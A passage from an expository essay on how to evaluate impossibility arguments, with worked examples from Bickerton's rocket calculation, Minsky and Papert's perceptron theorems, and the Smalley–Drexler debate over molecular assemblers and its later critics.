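If all of the explosive's energy goes into the motion of the exhaust, then ½*u*² equals the energy per kilogram. Bickerton's 1,500 calories per gram is about 6.28 million joules per kilogram, so *u* is about 3,540 metres per second, or 3.54 km/s. Escape takes about 11.2 km/s. Therefore:

*m*₀ / *m*₁ = e^(11.2 / 3.54) = e^3.16 ≈ 23.6

The rocket must burn about 22.6 kilograms of nitroglycerine for each kilogram that escapes. That is a large but finite amount, whereas Bickerton had concluded that no amount would be enough.

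Clarke's correction is that the rocket would need "at least ten pounds" of explosive per pound of payload. He gets this from the ratio of the two energies, and it is correct as a minimum. A rocket needs more because it uses energy to accelerate fuel it has not yet burnt, and because the exhaust carries energy away. In this example, only about 44 per cent of the chemical energy ends up in the part that escapes.

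Bickerton's phrase about the explosive having "nothing to carry" explains how a capable man could make the mistake. It sounds as generous as the Carnot argument, because he makes the task easier by dropping the payload, the tanks and the engines, and finds that it still cannot be done. But he also requires the explosive to lift itself, which makes the task far harder. Refuting a version that is easier in one respect but narrower in another doesn't show whether the designs excluded by the extra condition are feasible, and those designs include every real moon rocket.

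His two premises refer to different steps. Every design must give whatever escapes about 15,180 calories per gram, and this is possible. Nitroglycerine cannot give that much energy to all of its own mass, but no design needs it to. His argument works only if the reader takes these for the same step.

The calculation doesn't show that a nitroglycerine moon rocket would have worked. It ignores air resistance and the thrust needed to hold the rocket up while it climbs, and it assumes perfect conversion of energy. It also leaves out the mass of the empty tanks and engines. If they make up a tenth of the rocket's launch mass excluding payload, a single-stage rocket would fail, because only 4.2 per cent of the launch mass is left at burnout and the tanks and engines alone weigh more than that.

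A critic in 1926 could have published this second argument and been correct about single-stage rockets, but would have refuted only that narrower version of the proposal. If the same rocket has two stages, each providing half the speed, and drops the first stage's empty hardware on the way, the payload can be about 1.4 per cent of the launch mass. Rocket pioneers were already planning multi-stage boosters in the 1930s.

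Real rockets needed more margin than that. According to Clarke, Lunik II, which reached the Moon 33 years after Bickerton's paper, burned several hundred tons of kerosene and liquid oxygen to deliver a half-ton payload. Most of that fuel never rose more than a few miles above Russia.

### When the versions are merely similar

Often the simplified version only resembles the full proposal. It doesn't include the full proposal as a special case, it isn't a part of it, and the two share no step that anyone has shown to be impossible. The failure of the simplified version is then inductive evidence against the full proposal, and this evidence is strong if whatever caused the failure would also be present in the full proposal.

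Suppose a reader thinks the battery-airliner company's full-sized aircraft has a 40 per cent chance of working. The company then flies a one-tenth scale model, and a wing breaks off. Investigators find that the model's glue failed, and the full-sized aircraft will contain no glue. A bad batch of glue is equally likely whether or not the full design is sound, so the reader's estimate should stay at 40 per cent.

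Now let the cause be violent fluttering that comes from the shape of the wing. The reader judges that a model would break in this way 20 per cent of the time if the full design is sound and 90 per cent of the time if it is not. The new probability is:

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 13 per cent

A critic who reports only that "a prototype failed" has therefore left out most of the evidence.

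Advocates argue from similarity too, often more loosely than their critics. P. E. Cleator, who founded the British Interplanetary Society, reminded his readers that people had also thought heavier-than-air flight impossible until somebody achieved it. Richard van der Riet Woolley, who reviewed Cleator's book for *Nature* in 1936, replied that this analogy "may be misleading". He was right, because critics had also been correct to reject perpetual motion, and neither case is much evidence about rockets. Woolley was wrong about rockets for other reasons. He dismissed the whole scheme as essentially impracticable, and twenty years later, as the new Astronomer Royal, he told the press that space travel was "utter bilge", a year before Sputnik was launched.

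The same caution applies to Clarke's chapter. He collected predictions of impossibility that turned out to be wrong, so his collection cannot show how often such predictions are right.

### What the perceptron theorems covered

A case from computing combines a proof about a narrower version of a proposal with a guess about the rest. In the 1960s several groups were building perceptrons, learning machines pioneered by Frank Rosenblatt. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two mathematicians working on artificial intelligence, set out to discover exactly what these machines could and could not do, and published the results in *Perceptrons* (1969).

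A perceptron in their sense answers yes or no to a question about a figure made of black and white points. It begins with a fixed collection of simple tests, each of which usually looks at only a few points and returns 1 or 0. It then multiplies each result by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold:

Answer yes if and only if Σ *aᵢ* φᵢ(*X*) > θ

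Here *X* is the figure, φᵢ(*X*) is the result of the *i*th test, *aᵢ* is its weight and θ is the threshold. The machine learns by adjusting the weights and the threshold. It has only one layer of adjustable weights, so people now call it a single-layer perceptron.

The exclusive-or (XOR) task is a small example of the limitation. The machine receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and must answer yes if they differ. Each test uses one input, and the weights are *a*₁ and *a*₂.

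- When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so θ is at least 0.
- When only the first is 1, the answer must be yes, so *a*₁ > θ.
- When only the second is 1, the answer must again be yes, so *a*₂ > θ.
- When both are 1, the total is *a*₁ + *a*₂, which is more than 2θ and therefore more than θ. The machine answers yes, which is wrong.

No choice of weights avoids this, so no amount of training helps.

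Minsky and Papert made a similar argument with pictures. They asked whether a perceptron could classify figures as connected or disconnected when each of its tests sees only a small patch. They used four long figures that differ only at the two ends. The original figure is in separate pieces. Changing either end alone connects it, but changing both leaves it in pieces. For the perceptron to classify the two connected figures correctly, each change on its own must raise the total past the threshold. No test sees both ends, so when both ends change, the two increases add up and the total is higher still. The perceptron therefore wrongly classifies the last figure as connected.

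These proofs still hold, but their scope is less obvious. Minsky and Papert noted that a perceptron with no restriction on its tests could compute anything, because one of the tests could compute the answer itself. Their negative results therefore apply to restricted families of perceptrons, such as those whose tests each examine only a small patch or a limited number of points. Even restricted perceptrons can answer some questions easily. One can decide whether a figure is convex by checking three points at a time, because a figure is convex unless two of its points have a missing point on the line between them.

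The theorems also cover some machines with more than one layer. Liu, in *Reading Perceptron Book*, restates their result that a machine can compute parity, or whether the number of black points is odd, only if at least one of its tests looks at every point. The proof makes no assumption about how the tests work inside, so the result holds even if each test is an elaborate network of its own, as long as the machine's last stage is a weighted vote of the tests.

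But they leave out the networks that their opponents cared about. A network with a second layer can easily compute XOR. One unit fires if at least one input is 1, another fires if both are, and an output unit fires when the first has fired and the second has not. According to *The Perceptron Controversy*, a history of the dispute, layered networks can compute any logical function, because a single unit can compute NAND ("not both") and any logical function can be built from enough NAND units.

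Researchers in the 1960s knew that networks with several layers could represent far more than networks with one, but they lacked a good way to train them. Bernard Widrow, an engineer who had built such systems, later complained that Minsky and Papert had defined a perceptron so narrowly that they could prove it could do nothing. He thought their mathematics was good but their results were largely irrelevant to the more complicated networks he and others were working on.

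If F is the set of trainable networks with any number of layers, the theorems cover only a narrower version of the proposal, as Minsky and Papert acknowledged. They wrote that they saw no reason to suppose that the virtues of the simple machine would carry over to one with many layers. They argued from similarity that the extension was "sterile", but they called this an "intuitive judgment" and described confirming or rejecting it as an important research problem.

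Many readers overlooked the label. Papert (1988) recalled in *One AI or Many?* that people took the book as proof that the neural-network approach to modelling the mind was dead, when it had demonstrated "something much less". He blamed a culture that wanted a single verdict on each kind of machine. He and Minsky had asked what the networks were good for, and by his count more than half of the book consists of findings favourable to the networks. Papert was defending his own reputation here, and he admitted in the same essay that some hostility lay behind the work. He wrote that he and Minsky were driven partly by a belief that funding and research effort were being wasted on misleading applications. But the 1969 text supports him on the main point, since it does keep the theorems apart from the guess.

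In the 1980s researchers revived neural networks with backpropagation, a method that works backwards from an error at the output to calculate how to change each weight in every layer. Minsky and Papert had acknowledged that someone might discover a "powerful convergence theorem" for multilayer machines, meaning a guarantee that training would find the right weights. Backpropagation had no such general guarantee, but it worked well enough.

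Papert was not impressed at first. He described a small network that had learned XOR, which a single layer cannot do, after 2,232 repetitions of a training cycle. He wrote that an enthusiast could announce that neural networks lived, and a sceptic could whisper "But barely." Both would have been right, because the result refuted the claim that a multilayer network cannot learn XOR but gave little evidence about whether larger networks could learn anything useful. Researchers needed years of further experiments to show that they could. Today's language models are multilayer networks trained by backpropagation.

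O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the "sterile" remark the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. The remark was certainly wrong, and about something that turned out to matter enormously. But it was a guess, whereas Bickerton's error was a faulty deduction about all rockets. Minsky and Papert had correctly deduced the limits of some networks and then guessed badly about the others. A reader in 1969 who separated the deduction from the guess would have known that single-layer machines could not do certain tasks and that whether other networks could do them was still open.

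### The questions to ask, in order

1. Which designs would fulfil the full proposal, and under what conditions?
2. Which designs does the critic's argument rule out, whatever version the critic had in mind?
3. Do these include every design that would fulfil the proposal, either because the critic only dropped requirements or because all the designs need a step that the critic has shown to be impossible?
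4. If some designs escape, can anybody describe one, and what reason is there to think that it would work?
5. Did the refuted version fail for a reason that the surviving designs share?

If the answer to the third question is yes and the critic's own reasoning is sound, the proposal is infeasible and the judge can stop there. The last two questions matter only if at least one route survives, and they yield a degree of confidence instead of a verdict. If several routes survive, the judge also has to combine their chances. A failed prototype might show that the whole idea is hopeless, but only after someone has found out which designs are left and what was wrong with the prototype. People who draw that conclusion from the failure alone are making the mistake of starting with the fifth question.

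The most common error, which comes at the third question, is to refute S and conclude that F is impossible without stating the claim that connects them. This leaves the argument incomplete, even if the physics is good. Critics rarely omit the claim on purpose. They tend to overlook it because it seems too obvious to state, which is also why nobody checks it.

Someone judging a refutation can supply its missing premise, which usually has the form "Every design that would fulfil the proposal must ...". For the heat engine, the premise is that every such design must release at least 750 joules of waste heat for every 1,000 it takes in, and the second law supports this. For the reading of *Perceptrons* that Papert complained about, the premise is that every such design must have a single layer of adjustable weights, which Rosenblatt's contemporaries already knew to be false. For Bickerton's argument,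 the premise is that every such design must lift all of its own fuel out of the Earth's gravity.

Once someone has written the claim down, an advocate who rejects it should be able to name a design that contradicts it. In 1926, any rocket that burned its fuel on the way up would have been a counterexample.

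## Smalley's objection to atom-gripping fingers

Smalley first argued that assemblers would need impossible fingers, and two years later he argued that they would need enzymes and water. The later arguments were better than the famous one about fingers, and Drexler answered them less completely.

Smalley was already talking about fingers in 1997, when he gave the keynote speech at a Foresight Institute conference. In *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, an interview for the Los Angeles Times, Pescovitz asked him what stood in the way of a universal assembler. Smalley replied that a robot that picks up atoms needs fingers smaller than the atoms and has to be able to let go, but that fingers are too big and too sticky because they are made of atoms themselves.

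Smalley thought the robot needed so much control because when a new atom joins a structure, the atoms around it move too. He counted 10 or 20 of these surrounding atoms, each free to move in three directions, which makes up to 60 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). He said that a builder must control every one. He compared chemistry to love, saying that you cannot make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them at each other. But he said of building with a catalyst or an enzyme at the end of the finger, "I think you can do it."

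### Too fat and too sticky

In his Scientific American article of September 2001, Smalley called both finger problems fundamental and unavoidable. In the excerpts that Finney posted, Smalley argues that the electrons that bond atoms together respond to the exact position of every atom nearby, so an arm that inserts one atom disturbs all the others at the site. The machine would have to control those atoms too. Smalley imagined giving it an extra arm for each one, but objected that the arms would not fit because the whole region is only about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) on a side, which is the fat-fingers problem.

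A rough calculation supports Smalley on the geometry. Carbon atoms that are not bonded to each other stay about a third of a nanometre apart. A machine working on a surface can reach the reaction site only from above, so about nine fingers would fit into a square nanometre, even if each were a single atom thick. Fingers that thin would be too floppy to steer anything. Freitas and Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote Smalley as saying that five to 15 atoms take part in an ordinary reaction. If each of those atoms needs its own finger, the fingers will not fit.

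The sticky-fingers problem is the difficulty of releasing an atom once it has been put in place. A finger made of atoms holds another atom by attracting it or bonding to it. To leave the atom behind, the machine has to break that hold without breaking the atom's new bonds. If the hold is stronger than the new bonds, the atom comes away with the finger. Smalley wrote that it would "often be impossible" to release the atom in the right spot. That is probably true of most combinations of tool and atom, but a designer who can choose the combination needs only some of them to release cleanly.

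### One tool and one molecule

Drexler, Freitas, Merkle and five others replied in 2001 with *A Debate About Assemblers*. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Drexler was a research fellow, posted it with a reply to the Harvard chemist George Whitesides, according to the Foresight Institute's *IMM responds to critics in Scientific American*. Freitas and Merkle disputed both finger arguments in their 2004 book.

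Their answer to the fat-fingers problem is that many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tool brings the other to it. Researchers had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which uses a tiny electric current to image single atoms on a surface and can also alter them. If space were still too tight, ordinary chemistry could produce parts of 10 to 100 atoms in bulk, and the machine could assemble those. The ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, works in much the same way, joining whole amino acids in a set order without handling their atoms individually.

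Freitas and Merkle also cite the ribosome in response to the sticky-fingers problem. If stickiness made it impossible to build precise molecules by positioning their parts, ribosomes could not make proteins. This refutes Smalley's claim in its most general form but, like the example of living cells, is weak evidence that a dry machine could do the same. Smalley soon stressed this difference between cells and dry machines.

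Merkle gave a more direct answer in KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003). He and a colleague had calculated how a tool could add one carbon atom to a diamond surface. The tool inserts the atom, twists and pulls away, as in the Chemical & Engineering News drawing. After the insertion, a double bond still joins the carbon to the tool. One half of that bond depends on electron clouds overlapping side by side, so the twist breaks it. The pull breaks the other half, leaving the carbon on the surface. Merkle's tool is as sticky as Smalley said it would be, but twisting it allows it to release the carbon. This was an advocate's calculation and covered only one reaction, but a single clean release is enough to refute the claim that no tool can ever release an atom.

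In an angrier open letter in 2003, Drexler accused Smalley of publicly misrepresenting his work, and said that the fingers "solve no problems and thus appear in no proposals". He listed ten technical publications, going back to 1981, to show that he had always proposed positioning reactive molecules. Freitas and Merkle searched for a real proposal that used sticky fingers and found only an informal one, for a much larger machine whose plastic hand would dip blocks 0.45 cm across into glue.

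As a description of the technical literature, Smalley's assembler comes close to a hollow man, but he did not invent it. He wrote that it had "become popular" to imagine robots building things atom by atom, which was true, and Drexler's own popular book had encouraged this. The article went wrong by concluding, from its answer to this popular picture, that no mechanical nanobot was possible. That conclusion follows only if every assembler holds each atom separately, which a machine with one tool holding one reactive molecule does not do.

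### More fingers for larger blocks

Chemical & Engineering News, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed the open letter with three further letters on 1 December 2003. Baum (2003) introduced them in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. In the second letter, Smalley apologised for any offence and said he was pleased that Drexler agreed about the fingers. This overstated their agreement, since Drexler had called the fingers irrelevant.

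Smalley then extended the argument to Drexler's own proposal. He wrote that because a reactive molecule contains several atoms, a machine would need even more fingers to stop them going astray during the reaction.

This time Smalley was addressing the right target, but his premise was wrong. Drexler replied that the atoms in a molecule are already "sticky" and stay bonded to their neighbours, so they don't need fingers to hold them. Someone who carries a chair by its back does not need another hand for each leg. The comparison is imperfect because some bonds have to break in a reaction, and Smalley could fairly ask why only the intended ones would. Drexler answered that if the conditions give the wrong product, the designer must change them or choose a different product.

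In the fourth and last letter, Smalley restated his objection without mentioning fingers. He wrote that reactants have to follow a particular path through a "many-dimensional hyperspace" and that a robot arm pushing them along a few directions cannot keep them on it. He had made much the same point about 60 degrees of freedom in 1997, so "fingers" may always have been his shorthand for control in general. If so, Drexler's complaint that his proposal had no such fingers did not address Smalley's actual objection.

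Jones is sceptical of Drexler's scheme, but in Soft Machines' *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?* he argues that Smalley's reasoning would also imply that ordinary chemistry is impossible. Chemists don't steer the atoms in a flask, yet when they heat it they usually get a reasonable amount of the product they wanted.

Jones explains this by picturing every possible arrangement of the atoms as a point in a landscape whose height is energy. The starting materials lie in one deep basin and the product in another. A valley connects them over a mountain pass, and a few side valleys lead to unwanted products. The atoms could in principle reach any arrangement, but they almost never have the energy to climb the surrounding peaks, so nearly all of them take the easiest pass.

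The difference in height between the right pass and the next one determines how often a reaction goes wrong. In the simplest version of the theory:

Wrong reactions / right reactions ≈ e^(−Δ*E* / *kT*)

Δ*E* is the extra energy needed to cross the wrong pass, and *kT* is the typical energy of heat motion, about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. For comparison, breaking a carbon-carbon single bond takes about 3.6 electronvolts. If the wrong pass is 0.5 electronvolts higher, about four reactions in a billion go wrong. If it is only 0.1 electronvolts higher, about two in a hundred do, and a machine would make about 20 million mistakes in a billion steps. A mechanical arm therefore needs reactions with a large enough Δ*E*, but it does not need to control all 60 degrees of freedom.

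Jones adds that fixing one reactant at a chosen place on a surface makes things easier, because the atoms have fewer ways to move. His example is an experiment in which Hla and colleagues used an STM to make biphenyl, a molecule of two joined benzene rings, from two molecules of iodobenzene. They prepared the molecules with the tip, brought them together mechanically and then joined them. Jones suspects that Smalley's argument would rule out this sort of reaction.

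He also cautions that the experimenters worked at 20 K (−253 °C), presumably to stop the molecules from moving around, and that they had to add and remove electrons through the tip to make the reaction happen. Smalley was therefore right that simply pushing these molecules together was not enough, but wrong if he thought that only an enzyme could supply what was missing.

### Water or no water

In the second of the four letters, his reply to the open letter, Smalley posed another dilemma, based on a misread sentence. Drexler had written that assemblers, "like enzymes and ribosomes", neither have nor need fingers. Smalley quoted that phrase as if it meant that assemblers would use something like enzymes. He later explained that he had hoped Drexler had accepted that the robot arm needed an enzyme-like tool on its end.

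Smalley argued that if the tools are like enzymes, they can work only in water, so they cannot build anything that is unstable in water. He said that living things cannot make silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium, and that a machine with enzyme-like tools would never produce a radio or a laser. If the tools work without water, he argued, they depend on "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to explain that chemistry.

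The first half of the dilemma does not apply to Drexler's proposal. In the third letter, Drexler described nanofactories, fixed factories in which computers control molecular machines and conveyors carry parts between them. He said that they contain no enzymes, no living cells and no swarms of roaming nanobots. (How far this differs from what he proposed in 1986 is a separate question.)

Smalley's premise about water was also out of date. Drexler told KurzweilAI that experiments since 1984, beginning with Alexander Klibanov's at MIT, had shown many enzymes working well in non-aqueous surroundings. This was a good reply, but he made it outside the four letters, so it did not appear in the magazine exchange. It also does not show that a tool similar to an enzyme would work in a vacuum, rather than in another liquid, or that it could build a silicon crystal.

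The second half of the dilemma does apply, because Drexler was proposing selective chemistry on dry surfaces. He had to explain what would do the work that water and enzymes do in a cell.

Drexler began his reply with chemical vapour deposition, an existing process in which gases react to leave a solid film on a surface. It can produce diamond and semiconductors without enzymes or water, so Smalley had exaggerated when he said that all such chemistry had eluded us. But the process does not let a chemist choose where each atom lands, and Drexler needed similar reactions to happen at chosen sites.

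He relied on three effects for that. Holding the reactants in position prevents most unwanted encounters between them. Chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site can partly replace a solvent or a catalyst. In *Smalley, Drexler and the monster in Lake Michigan*, a contributor to a mailing list explained that an enzyme does something similar by surrounding the reactants with a pattern of charges and of water-attracting and water-repelling regions. Finally, a machine can hold two reactants in the best orientation while they vibrate against each other more than a trillion times a second.

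Drexler expected each step to take about a millionth of a second, which allows at least a million collisions per step. Even a reaction that succeeds in only one collision in 100,000 would fail to occur in only about one step in 22,000. But any wrong reaction that can start from the same position also has at least a million chances to occur. Drexler claimed digital reliability only for "suitably chosen reactants", and the dispute was largely about how many such reactants exist.

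Drexler left most of the details to *Nanosystems*, whose analysis, he said, had withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny. Moriarty thought very few scientists had read the book, which, if true, makes that record less reassuring. Smalley had also asked how the machine would detect damage and correct its errors. Drexler listed engineering remedies, including noise margins and spare components, but did not work through any of them for a molecular machine. A letter to a magazine has little room for that, but without it readers had to take his answer on trust.

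### A very short list

Smalley made his best objection in his final letter. Drexler had said that designers could always choose different conditions or a different product. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that the combinations which work reliably could be "anything but a very, very short list".

This objection applies directly to the full proposal and doesn't depend on fingers or water. It is also weaker than what Smalley had said in 2001, because a short list of reactions still includes some that work. How much it matters depends on what the advocates claim. A ribosome builds an enormous variety of proteins by repeating essentially one reaction on about 20 kinds of amino acid, so a machine with very few reactions might still be useful. But a short list would contradict the 1986 claim that assemblers could build virtually any stable pattern of atoms. It would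 also be hard to reconcile with the "chemically diverse structures" that Drexler was still promising in 2003.

The requirement is stricter for a machine that copies itself, because its reactions have to be enough to make all of its own parts, including the tools that carry out those reactions. A list of reactions long enough to make diamond rods could be too short to make the machine that makes the rods.

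Smalley had the last word in his magazine exchange with Drexler. Merkle complained to KurzweilAI that Smalley had ignored published designs for molecular tools and quantum-chemical calculations of what they would do. Freitas and Merkle later wrote that the failure of some reactions does not rule out a great number of workable ones. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the workable ones exist. A proper answer would list enough reactions to build a specified machine, with an error rate for each, whereas the drawing Drexler supplied for the feature showed one reaction.

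Philip Moriarty, a Nottingham physicist, doubted that molecular manufacturing would work for arbitrary materials, but had won funding to test mechanosynthesis in his own laboratory. In an interview quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he later said that Smalley "misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis" and made flawed objections to the physical chemistry behind Drexler's proposals, but had also raised "other important criticisms".

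Moriarty's verdict on the chemistry is more credible because he, like Jones, shares Smalley's doubts about the larger scheme. He did not say there which criticisms he thought important. He most likely meant the short list, because Moriarty (2005), in *Nanotechnology: radical new science or plus ça change?*, had argued that mechanosynthesis could work only for a narrow range of materials.

### What each man concluded from the other's failure

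Both men also drew conclusions from how badly the other had argued. In his open letter, Drexler cautiously suggested that nobody had found a valid criticism, writing that Smalley's reliance on a straw man might lead "a thoughtful observer to suspect" this.

If Smalley had studied *Nanosystems* carefully and found no better objection than the one about fingers, that would be some evidence that no better objection exists, since he was a Nobel prize-winning chemist. But his article criticised the popular picture, and people who do that tend to miss the technical proposal whether or not that proposal is sound. His mistake was therefore very weak evidence about mechanosynthesis. Smalley raised a better objection later that year.

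Drexler ended the open letter by using one of Smalley's own remarks against him. Smalley had told a journalist in 2000 that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong. The joke was fair, but a general remark about scientists cannot show whether a particular reaction works.

In his last letter, Smalley wrote that Drexler, by his "failure to provide a working strategy", had implicitly agreed that the idea could not work, even while explicitly denying it. As a claim about what Drexler believed, this is plainly wrong, because Drexler had said in print a few paragraphs earlier that the principles were sound.

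He had also sketched a strategy. Researchers would first use self-assembly, in which molecules fit themselves together, to make molecular machines that work in solution. They would use those machines to gain limited control over where reactions happen, and then use that control to build better machines. The sketch specified no reactions or machines, and Smalley was entitled to find it inadequate.

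Even if Drexler had offered no support for his claim, that would not have proved Smalley's claim that the machine could never exist.

The omission still suggests that little of the detailed chemistry had been worked out by 2003. Drexler had worked on the subject for over twenty years and had every reason to give his best example when a famous chemist asked for one, but he answered mostly with general principles. We can't tell from this whether more work would have supplied the missing details.

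### Fear, funding and security

Both men treated the question as more than academic. Smalley was a leading supporter of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the American government's research programme, and Baum reports that he thought talk of nanotechnology's dangers threatened public support for the field. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had published a widely read warning in Wired in April 2000, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* had followed in 2002. The Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots* quotes a report on the social effects of nanotechnology in which Smalley called nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy".

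Smalley's last letter describes a talk to about 700 school pupils near Houston. They had written essays beforehand, and he read the best 30. Nearly half assumed self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. He told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

Drexler worried about the military consequences of dismissing molecular manufacturing. He thought it would be so productive that failing to develop it in a competitive world would amount to "unilateral disarmament". He argued that telling the public the technology was impossible would leave the United States unprepared and expose researchers to a backlash when people found out otherwise.

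Both sides also had money at stake. A week before the letters appeared, Congress had passed a bill authorising $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research. Drexler wanted the programme to include molecular manufacturing, which its leaders had rejected as a goal. The Foresight Institute, which he chaired, said that Smalley had attacked the idea because he feared for government funding. This explanation fits Smalley's own remarks, but it comes from his opponent's organisation and does not affect whether the reactions work.

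These stakes help explain why Smalley argued for impossibility when his evidence supported something weaker. A frightened pupil would get little comfort from hearing that the list of reliable reactions is probably short. But his finger arguments were a poor way to calm that fear because, as Freitas and Merkle point out, they are objections to mechanosynthesis, not to self-replication. Bacteria copy themselves without mechanical fingers, so even if Smalley's arguments had fully succeeded, they would not have ruled out other kinds of dangerous replicators.

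Drexler asked in both of his letters for an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing. Smalley did not respond to the request in either of his.

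## Objections to the detailed nanotechnology proposal and the experiments since

Several scientists did study Drexler's detailed proposal, and their objections are harder to answer than Smalley's. Two physicists questioned its surface chemistry and its rigid machinery, and in 2006 a national committee concluded that nobody could yet predict how well such machines would work. Since 2025 a Canadian company has reported experiments that answer some of these objections.

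### What *Nanosystems* calculates

In *Nanosystems*, Drexler analyses rigid machines with parts a few nanometres across, made mostly of diamond-like materials and working in a vacuum. His largest example is a factory that would weigh about a kilogram and make about a kilogram of product an hour.

The book's last chapters sketch possible routes from the laboratories of 1992 to building such machines, but the main calculations do not depend on any of them. Drexler used his method of exploratory engineering throughout. For example, his computer uses sliding rods that block or release one another, because he could predict their behaviour more confidently than that of electrons in equally small circuits. If the rod computer would work, computers at least that good are possible.

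His treatment of heat is a good example of the method. All the atoms in a machine vibrate, so a tool aimed at one atom might hit its neighbour. Drexler models the tool as a weight on a spring, for which the typical displacement σ (the standard deviation) is given by:

σ² = *kT* / *kₛ*

Here *kₛ* is the stiffness of the spring and *kT* is again the energy of heat motion. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a σ of about 0.02 nm. Suppose the wrong reaction happens only if the tool strays at least 0.1 nm to either side. The tool will stray that far about nine times in ten million. Doubling the stiffness cuts this to about four times in a trillion, so a designer who is unsure of the figures can add a large safety margin by making the arm thicker.

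A margin of this kind protects against a wrong number but not against an effect the designer left out. For example, a stiffer arm will not help if the atoms on a surface rearrange when the tool arrives. Drexler's lower bound therefore holds only if he included every effect that matters, and his best-informed critics looked for effects he had missed or underrated.

### Moriarty on surfaces and materials

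Philip Moriarty approved of diamond as a material for mechanosynthesis, but in the interview quoted by IEEE Spectrum he objected to the claim that the same schemes would extend to practically every element in the periodic table.

Moriarty argued this at length with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. In December 2004 Richard Jones published an eight-page letter from Moriarty in the Soft Machines post *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* The letter criticised Robert Freitas's scheme for the first steps towards building diamond structures. Phoenix replied, and the resulting 56-page correspondence appeared on Soft Machines the following month.

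Surfaces are difficult to work with because their atoms have too few neighbours to form all their usual bonds. An atom inside a diamond or silicon crystal bonds to four others. An atom on a freshly cut face has lost some of those bonds, so it tends to pair up with another surface atom or react with whatever comes near. Chemists can make a surface less reactive by capping the spare bonds with hydrogen, a process called passivation, but a builder then has to remove a cap before attaching anything.

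In an exchange on Soft Machines with Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, Jones compared the basic operations of mechanosynthesis to a computer's machine code. The operations would be to uncap point A on a surface, pick up a building block from a reservoir, move it to point A, bond it there and replace the cap if necessary. Any object would have to be built from steps like these. According to Jones, much of the debate between Moriarty and Phoenix was about which steps the physics of surfaces would permit. He believed the limits on these steps would restrict the choice of materials.

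In her reply on the Foresight Institute's site, Peterson granted that the first builders would be "very constrained". She expected the range of materials to widen as the machines improved, though she could not list the reactions this would require. She saw no argument that the route was blocked in principle.

Phoenix could give a narrower answer. His own design for a primitive nanofactory assembles its products from small diamond-like blocks, so it does not need most of the periodic table. Moriarty's objection about other materials does not refute a feasibility claim limited to such products, but it does refute Drexler's much broader claim of 1986 unless somebody can show how the chemistry would extend to those materials.

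Jones complained that Drexler's supporters tend to say "if x doesn't work, then we'll just try y". He argued that each system they discard takes them further from a machine that could make any combination of atoms that chemistry allows. Discarding systems does narrow the range of things that could be made, but a single working system would still be enough for some useful machine. Jones credited Freitas and Merkle with making proposals specific enough to criticise.

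In 2008 Freitas and Merkle published an even more specific proposal, *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis*. They described nine molecular tools made of carbon, germanium and hydrogen, and used quantum chemistry to calculate 65 reaction sequences and 354 side reactions that might spoil them. According to their calculations, the tools could build diamond, recharge one another after use and make copies of themselves. Freitas and Merkle expected high reliability at 80 K (−193 °C) and moderate reliability at room temperature.

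This comes closest to answering Smalley's objection about the short list of reliable reactions. But it was entirely a calculation, and Moriarty wanted experiments. He began his own at Nottingham in October 2008, after nearly four years of discussion with Freitas. His group later tilted single pairs of silicon atoms back and forth using only mechanical force, which was far short of building with diamond.

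### Jones on heat, stickiness and biology

Jones set out his general case in a 2004 book, also called *Soft Machines*. Water molecules constantly bombard a very small object in water. The object also sticks readily to other surfaces, and the water it moves through seems extremely thick at that scale. Cells use these conditions. Random heat motion moves proteins around until they fit together, and molecular motors work by bending. Jones concluded that engineers should learn from these soft, flexible designs rather than try to shrink the rigid machinery of ordinary factories.

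Advocates reply that Drexler's machines would operate in a sealed vacuum, where no liquid would batter them or slow them down, and that the spring calculation covers the remaining vibration. Surfaces still attract each other in a vacuum, but Drexler designed bearings in which the atoms of the two surfaces do not line up. The attraction then stays nearly constant as one surface slides over the other, so little holds the bearing in any one position.

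This answer works well for a sealed factory but poorly for a medical robot in the bloodstream, which would have to cope with water whatever conditions it was built in. Jones's objection therefore applies to only some of the things that advocates have promised.

The success of biology is weaker evidence against rigid machines than it first appears. It shows that soft machines work well in water, but cells evolved in water from other cells, so evolution could never have tested a diamond gear in a vacuum.

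Jones later asked the advocates more precise questions in Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. He began with the stability of the machine parts. About a quarter of the roughly 1,400 atoms in a 2 nm cube of diamond are on the surface, where they may rearrange and change the shape of the part. Illustrations of molecular gears leave this out and show the gears as if they were carved from a larger block of diamond. His other challenges included friction, the loose fit between parts caused by heat motion, and feeding raw materials into the vacuum without letting in anything else.

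Advocates would cap the outer atoms with hydrogen and check each part by computer simulation. Jones accepted simulation as long as its users tested it against reality, and he was encouraged by a tool tip that Drexler and the chemist Damian Allis had designed using modern quantum chemistry. Freitas and Merkle welcomed the criticisms of Jones and Moriarty and included them in a long list of unsolved problems with their own scheme. They said the list was almost certainly incomplete.

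The two critics disagreed about the best way forward. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that looked into the subject, found that Jones, like Drexler, expected more progress from the soft, biology-like route. Moriarty was more enthusiastic about the hard route, which uses scanning probe microscopes to place atoms directly.

### What the 2006 review could not predict

In 2006 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, published *A Matter of Size*, a review of the country's nanotechnology programme that Congress had required. The report included a discussion of molecular manufacturing that was close to the independent review Drexler wanted.

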